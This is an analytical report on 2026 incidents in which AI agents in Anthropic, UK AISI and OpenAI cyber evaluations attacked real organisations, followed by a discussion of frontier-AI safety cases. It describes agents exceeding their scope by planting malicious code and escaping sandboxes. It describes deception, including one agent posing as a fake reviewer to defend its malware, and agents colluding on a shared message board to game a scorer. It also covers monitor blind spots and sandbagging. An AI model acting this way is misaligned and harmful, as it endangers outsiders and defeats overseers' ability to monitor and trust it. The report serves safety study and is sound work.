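In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's main evidence was the reasoning the models wrote before acting, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this assessment and conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. It now attributes the behaviour to the open internet connection and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and the other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

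*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not prove misalignment, and notes that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. In this case, however, Anthropic started with the benign explanation and abandoned much of it after further tests.

The most informative tests used resampling, in which researchers edit what the model has just seen and restart it from that point in the transcript. Anthropic did this when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. When signs that the internet was real were added, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was or might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without these signs. If it had proceeded only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, doubts about that should have made it stop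 more often.

Mythos 5 did not upload the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the system was on the public internet. In 22 per cent of these replays, it looked for a simulated route instead. This is partly favourable to the model, since it avoided a target that it could no longer describe as simulated.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly described only 1 per cent as real during the run. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the false statement in the prompt and Anthropic asked them directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself.

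Another result is harder to attribute to the prompt. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88 per cent shortly after the model decided on the upload, then fell to almost zero by the time it published the package. The model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27 per cent against 13) when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

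Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to attack. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it kept interacting with the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining interaction was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

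The research model had given Anthropic some hope in July, because it was the most recent of the three and the only one to stop when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had the same chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

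All these experiments have limits. Each replay starts from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue. Another AI model simulated the responses of outside systems in the longer replays, and AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down.

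The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a closed network, so the failure of A was necessary for the harm. But a more careful model could have found the open connection and left it alone. Under Hawkins and colleagues' guidance, developers should make a separate claim about how a system behaves outside its defined context, and Anthropic lacked adequate evidence for one. It had never tested a model in an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

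Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but it found two likely contributors. First, many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. Second, the released version of Mythos 5 was not trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks the way. Anthropic had trained another version on these tasks, but employees found the one without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake.

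### Replaying the scenario with newer models

Anthropic built a simulated exercise to test whether other models would behave similarly. The exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into an outside organisation's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
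|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the absolute rates are much less certain. An AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear permission.

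The exercise also can't fully show what a model would do when real people could get hurt. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was fake, which it was. The same reasoning would be dangerous on the real internet, but a test run entirely in a simulation can't establish how often a model would mistake the real internet for a fake one.

In another set of simulations, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment where their actions run. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate, at 70 per cent. Mythos 5 and some other models therefore try to push past boundaries even outside hacking exercises.

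### Monitors that shared the models' assumption

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor uses a Claude model to read transcripts afterwards and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, so it was unlikely to report the incident. The transcript included Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor relied on this to class the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

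The monitor was meant to catch the model's errors, but it accepted the most important one as fact. Ariane 5's backup computer was similarly useless because it ran the same faulty software as the active one. Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor would not always solve the problem. The monitor would have caught the research model's attack, but probably only because that model eventually recognised the harm and wrote about it. A monitor that judged each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, might have caught both cases.

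Anthropic's coding product has an automatic mode in which a classifier blocks dangerous actions, and this second safeguard seems to have had a related weakness. The classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suspects the last figure was so low because the research model's run looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

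Since the incidents, Anthropic has added monitors that stop a run when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour in these transcripts, though it built them after learning what had gone wrong. A monitor that checks for an open connection should also rely less on what the model says about its surroundings.

### METR's investigation

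Almost all the evidence about the incidents comes from Anthropic, which has commissioned METR to investigate them independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, METR published an outline of how outsiders could investigate such behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Investigators would need to run the models themselves and interview staff, and a full investigation could take weeks or months.

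METR has since published two other studies of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on Anthropic's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents.

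## The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI incidents: protected assets and separate runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave models internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's evaluations reached the internet by mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the models AISI was testing used that access to target real people. AISI ran the models in a sandbox that protected only AISI's own systems. In a separate incident the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies after agents in hundreds of runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate began to work together.

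### 122 runs with the internet switched on

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that evaluators use to test whether a model can break in. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and, like Anthropic, it switched off the developers' classifiers.

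In ten runs, an agent went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 per cent. The other five models had no incidents, but this is limited evidence that they reliably stay in bounds. Even if they shared a true rate of 6 per cent, 44 runs would pass without an incident about one time in fifteen.

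The most serious case was a long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's reconstruction of it. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for keywords from the exercise and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It then proposed a change containing malicious code. When someone publicly warned that the change was malware, the agent denied it, then posed as an independent reviewer on a second account to support the denial. It also used invented names to email the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept.

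AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The agent came closest to causing harm when a member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in their own isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed.

### Whose systems the sandbox protected

AISI insists that no model escaped, which is true in the sense AISI intends. The agents ran on virtual machines that isolated them from the rest of AISI's infrastructure, and none of them tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. They reached GitHub through a connection that AISI had opened for them.

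But "the sandbox held" describes only AISI's assets. The agent could reach the maintainers of the GitHub project over an open connection, with no comparable barrier in between. Their safety depended on an assumption in A, that the agents would use the internet only to fetch what they needed for the exercise. As with the neighbour above the certified boiler, the main safeguard could work perfectly without protecting them.

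AISI had not told the agents about this assumption. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't say how the agents could use the open internet. AISI left this out because it had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The safety of people outside therefore depended on that training, although AISI was running the evaluation partly because nobody knew what these models would do.

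An evaluator can avoid this confusion by asking whose property each barrier protects. Anthropic's separation of its tests from its own customer data had the same one-sided effect. The question is easy to overlook because the people who build a sandbox usually work for the organisation it protects, and they will hear about a breach of their own systems long before an affected GitHub user works out where to complain.

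### A risk judgement made for weaker models

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, but it concedes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the reverse of the Ariane 5 error, in which engineers reused old software on a new flight path. AISI tested new models under the old conditions, which changed S in the general safety claim, so the old estimate of r no longer applied.

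The earlier judgement may well have been correct when AISI made it. A weaker model that tried to deceive a maintainer would probably have written something unconvincing, or given up. A clean record with weaker models is therefore partly evidence of their limited ability, and that evidence doesn't apply to a more capable model. This is easy to overlook because the test itself hasn't changed.

AISI could have provided more limited internet access. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Evaluators will also have to justify internet access in each case instead of getting it by default.

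No one was watching the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff responded quickly, stopping every run within an hour of the alert. But the first unsanctioned actions date from 25 July, and the delay before the alert mattered more to the people affected than the hour it took to respond.

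### The maintainer who refused the code

In the most serious case, the safeguard that worked was a maintainer of the project, whom AISI had never met. The maintainer examined the proposed change and refused it despite the fake reviewer's support. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

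Boeing also relied on people to catch a fault, but the pilots knew they were flying a Boeing aircraft. The maintainer did not know that an evaluation was under way or that its safety depended on a careful reading of one proposed change. AISI could not train the maintainer, check how often they made mistakes or ask them to be more careful during the evaluation.

One refusal is also weak evidence about the next attempt. If maintainers catch such a change nine times out of ten, an agent that tries ten projects would have a 65 per cent chance of getting malicious code into at least one of them. A safety case could assume that strangers will be vigilant, but it would need evidence of how vigilant they are, and they might reasonably object to being relied on as a safeguard.

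### Agents that used what others had left behind

The table counts each run as a separate trial, but the runs were not entirely separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI reports that in one of its two unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

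So comparing the models by their run counts is less reliable than it looks. If AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone, there would have been no token for it to find. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may also have gone wrong because an earlier one did, and if so they provide less evidence than nine independent runs would. Mythos 5 still looks considerably worse than the other models in this test, but the run counts aren't enough to calculate a reliable margin of error for the difference.

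### OpenAI's shared service

This kind of contact between runs was central to the OpenAI incident. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the evaluation was meant to run without internet access. Each agent had its own isolated environment and was meant to work alone. But all the agents installed software packages from the same internal service, and they discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

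Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

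Besides Hugging Face, the agents also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

### Why a single run was the wrong unit of analysis

Isolating each run supports the claim that a single agent can do only a limited amount with its own tools and the time available. To extend that claim to thousands of agents, an evaluator has to assume that nothing one agent discovers reaches the others.

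Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires three separate discoveries and that each run has a one-in-500 chance of making any one of them. A lone agent makes all three with probability (1/500)³, or one in 125 million. Among 1,000 isolated runs, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is still only about one in 125,000. If the agents can share, however, each discovery has to turn up only once, anywhere. The chance of that is

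1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

for each discovery, and about 65 per cent for all three. No agent has become any cleverer, and a test of one agent would have given the same result in both cases.

Each additional agent on OpenAI's shared service could make the others more capable, whereas each additional Waymo car in San Francisco made the others worse off because the staff they shared became a bottleneck. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would be useful to the rest. Another took over the notes of an agent with the same task and less time left. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

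The tasks that the agents discussed are further evidence that OpenAI needed to look at the runs together. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

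Looking at one run at a time can hide the danger of an impossible task, because the agent in that run fails and scores zero. ExploitGym gave many agents impossible tasks at once, and some had enough budget to keep trying for days. Although their tasks differed, these agents all needed a way to get a passing score without a real solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer for any task, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

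ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, which is more than the 22 per cent that OpenAI's models had never solved. The difference may be because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct answer, regardless of how the agent had found it.

The shared message board also affected what agents were willing to do. One agent paused, reasoning that its instructions did not permit it to harm real infrastructure. Another then posted a go-ahead on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and left. An evaluator who tested the first agent alone might have seen it pause and concluded that the model would not harm real infrastructure. In the general safety claim, each agent's environment included the other agents, but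 E did not describe them.

OpenAI could have noticed this earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. OpenAI later disclosed that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run. In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion without identifying OpenAI as the attacker.

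### What the investigators' dates left out

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. OpenAI set the period they were to examine, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

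These dates are suitable for finding out what happened to Hugging Face, because the last significant attack on it was on 13 July, but less suitable for finding out why. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and they went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July. The investigation did not cover either period, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or OpenAI's plans for fixing them.

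OpenAI believes training reinforced the behaviour, because unauthorised probing and the more serious kinds of communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. That explanation is plausible, but the outside investigators did not test it. They looked for agents that had erased evidence from their own transcripts and found none that had succeeded by 13 July. They could not rule out that some succeeded later, when the agents had gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

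The choice of transcripts imposed another limit. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. This was a sensible way to reconstruct the attack, but it largely excluded agents that failed without misbehaving. Those agents are also needed to estimate how often an agent with an impossible task misbehaves.

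OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for Wijk and colleagues, but invited them back twice, with more data each time, after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They needed the models because the transcripts were far too long to read themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it misled them, although they noticed no instance of this.

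### The case for blaming the tests

The security expert Bruce Schneier blames the rules of the AISI test more than the models. After reading the exact prompt, which AISI published, he concluded that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). He compares them to a genie that grants a wish to the letter. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point to Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*): "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind such incidents.

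OpenAI has since produced some experimental support for this view. It built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. If changing the instructions and software can make that much difference, whoever chose the original ones bears much of the responsibility.

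Schneier's argument fits AISI's test better than OpenAI's. AISI's prompt listed some permitted systems and some forbidden ones, which left the status of anything else, such as a GitHub project, unclear. ExploitGym's instructions, by contrast, required agents to use one specific weakness and included a warning that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and joined in anyway. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published its prompt, so outsiders can't check the wording.

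### The case for blaming the models

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more troubled by the models. He told Scientific American that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised, and that this is now happening at several developers that have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. He takes this as a sign that the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training.

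AISI's results partly support him. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. But the mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Permissive conditions also did not make misbehaviour inevitable. The conditions were similarly permissive for all seven models, and five of them took no unsanctioned action. At OpenAI, some agents refused to join an attack that hundreds of others were carrying out from the same message board.

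The agents' beliefs are less clear. AISI cannot yet say when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes its evidence so far as mixed. If the agent thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, its fault was closer to carelessness than to malice, but the risk to the maintainers was the same. AISI has asked METR to review the incident independently, and in August they were still deciding what the review would cover.

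OpenAI attributes its own incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This combination was less rare than OpenAI's phrase "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" suggests. More than a fifth of the tasks had defeated every model that OpenAI had tried, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been writing to one another since May. Each of these conditions was present in ordinary evaluations, so they were bound to coincide eventually.

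A test designer can close a connection or remove an impossible task in an afternoon, whereas changing how a model behaves takes further training. OpenAI is attempting both. But a repaired test protects people only while the model is being tested, and customers already use GPT-5.6 Sol. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the recent incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. OpenAI was using monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on many of its training runs, but it had not applied them to this evaluation. When it later ran the current version of the monitors on the evaluation's records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

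## Safety cases for frontier AI models

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A model can therefore cause harm while only its developer is using it, and some developers now publish arguments that such internal use is safe. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Anthropic includes them in its periodic risk reports. Both companies rely heavily on arguments from inability, in which a system is considered safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm, whatever its inclinations.

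### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme harmfully

A model schemes if it knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions. It is hard to prove that a model has no such goal, because a scheming model would try to look well behaved. Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind therefore argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it tried. Their safety case concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings, including how the developers monitor the model. The argument has three steps:

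1. A scheming model can cause severe harm only if it has both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The logic is valid, and the second step only has to show that one of the abilities is missing. But doubt about the first step limits how reliable any test can make the argument. If a reader is only 80 per cent confident that severe harm requires both abilities, even perfect tests can't make the argument more than 80 per cent reliable.

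DeepMind supported the first step with published research and an analogy. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a scheming AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. For the second step, DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no concerning level of either ability in the 2025 models it tested. A year later, a Mythos 5 agent in AISI's evaluation posed as an independent reviewer to defend its own malicious code. The maintainer wasn't fooled, but the attempt is a reason not to assume that newer models would do as badly on the stealth tests.

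### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people examined this argument, each for about a day a week over three months. To counter the developers' bias towards confirming their own case, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They found DeepMind's case unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

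The reviewers challenged the first step by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty configuration update from CrowdStrike caused a crash that affected 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one change went through a privileged channel and got past the ordinary checks without stealth, so a scheming model with access to such a channel might not need stealth either.

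DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss is below this threshold, so the CrowdStrike outage is the only counter-example left. It is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but it doesn't show how often a saboteur would succeed. A saboteur has to find a sufficiently harmful change and get it past the checks, whereas an accident happens if just one of a huge number of routine updates goes wrong.

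To assess the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They concluded that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. They reached much the same conclusion about situational awareness. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

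Sandbagging can greatly weaken the evidence from a failed test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the test 95 per cent of the time, and a model that has it and tries its best fails 5 per cent of the time. If we assume the model tries its best, a failed test lowers the chance that it has the ability to 0.6 per cent. But if a model with the ability would fail on purpose half the time, a failed test lowers the chance only to 5.8 per cent. A model has to recognise a test to sandbag it, so poor results on the awareness tests are some reassurance, although a model that recognises tests could sandbag those as well.

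### The same weights in a different system

The reviewers also found DeepMind's term "AI model" unclear, since it could mean the language model alone or the language model with its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The ambiguity matters because a developer may test one configuration while its employees use another.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding model could get a harmful change past a human reviewer. Testers have the model try 200 times, each time in a fresh session, and the reviewer catches every attempt. The model's chance of success per attempt is then below about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The company deploys the model with a notes file that persists between sessions, so that it can keep track of the staff's preferences. After three months, the file contains every comment the reviewer has made. The comments all concern program logic, because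 the reviewer never opens configuration files. The model can now work out from the file that a harmful change to a configuration file would go unnoticed.

Nobody has changed the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, but the limit of 1.5 per cent no longer applies. The testers measured

P(harmful change gets through | these weights, no notes),

while the company's safety depends on

P(harmful change gets through | these weights, three months of notes).

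Boeing's simulator tests had a similar gap, because they reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other alarms. A new tool can have the same effect as memory, but sooner. If the company let the model search internal documents, the model could read the review policy on its first day.

Testing the model with notes and tools would give a better estimate, but only for those the testers thought of. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a large model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that its risks change with scaffolding and further training. A safety case for the weights alone therefore covers very little, while one for the deployed system covers more, but someone has to review it whenever an employee connects a new tool.

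The term "internal deployment" raised similar problems. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind's own staff might use the model, but found no details about which teams would use it, for what purposes or under what oversight. The term could even cover all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and develops Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. The same model might tidy a research team's charts or write Android updates, but an error in an update could reach vastly more people. The reviewers concluded that the case might need far stronger evidence than DeepMind had provided.

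DeepMind's analogy with human employees also depends on how the oversight works. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can realistically check, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers may also tire of alerts or come to trust the model too much.

The safety case also doesn't specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it, and the reviewers wanted it to do so. DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each level of ability that it considers critical. According to the reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. But some of the tested abilities are useful in products, so DeepMind is working to improve abilities that the argument depends on the models not having.

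### How Anthropic assesses the risk of misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. Its section on misalignment concentrates on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. It considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting code to help future models, or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic breaks down the risk from each kind of misalignment as

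risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

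Many of these judgements depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. This argument from inability closely resembles DeepMind's claim about stealth. In tests, the models were bad at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical commentary.

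Mowshowitz disputes that safeguards are somewhat likely to stop an unknown misalignment that appears across many situations. If such a misalignment exists, Anthropic's checks have already missed it, so there is less reason to trust them afterwards. A calculation with invented numbers supports this objection. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having strong covert capabilities, and consider two cases:

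| | Chance of hidden misalignment | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak covert capabilities | 1% | 10% |
| Strong covert capabilities | 20% | 90% |

Averaged over both cases, the chance of hidden misalignment is about 2 per cent and safeguards miss 14 per cent of the harm. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of 0.27 per cent of the potential harm. The correct figure, 1 per cent, is nearly four times as high because a model with hidden misalignment is more likely than average to be good at hiding. Anthropic's formula is correct only if the last factor describes how safeguards perform against models that have already passed the earlier checks.

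Anthropic also argues that a model would have to attempt harmful actions several times and that its monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitors examine a share c of all actions and recognise a harmful one with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ.

One of Anthropic's monitors examines a quarter of the potentially impactful actions that models take in the most common coding tools. If it recognised half of the harmful actions it examined, it would have a 12.5 per cent chance of catching a single attempt and a 74 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. Other monitors would raise these figures. But this calculation assumes that the model doesn't choose where to act. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.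 It could then make all ten attempts in those gaps.

Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. It still thought the arguments in this section probably supported a rating of "very low".

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published their review of this section in October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

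A model can deliberately cause a catastrophe only if it is able to, is inclined to, and is not stopped. Capability is probably the easiest of these to judge from outside, because a model that can't finish a long project tends to fail visibly. Inclination is harder to judge because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, a concern METR (2026) raised in March when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. As for stopping a model, Anthropic's monitoring had not detected the attacks on real companies during its cyber evaluations, and Anthropic found them only by searching old transcripts.

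If limited capability is the main reason that the risk is low, the risk will rise as models improve unless something else improves too. Suppose a model that could cause a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of being inclined to, and that safeguards would fail to stop it 30 per cent of the time. If the chance that the model is capable is 1 per cent, the total risk is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 per cent.

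If that chance rises to 50 per cent, the risk rises to 1.5 per cent, even though the model's inclinations and the safeguards have not changed. These numbers are invented, and the real increase could be larger, since a more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards. Developers therefore need good evidence about inclinations and safeguards before the argument from inability fails, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic did not yet have such evidence.

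Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had no chance to test the models or monitors for it, so where they agree with Anthropic, they are giving an informed opinion about the company's own account. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made some minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

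### When tests stop measuring inability

Evidence of inability is already becoming harder to get, because it depends on finding tasks that a model fails. A task that the model passes shows only that the limit of its ability is higher. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence that included the trend from earlier models and some poor decisions the model made in an open-ended research task. This judgement may well be sound, but it is based on a trend rather than a measured limit.

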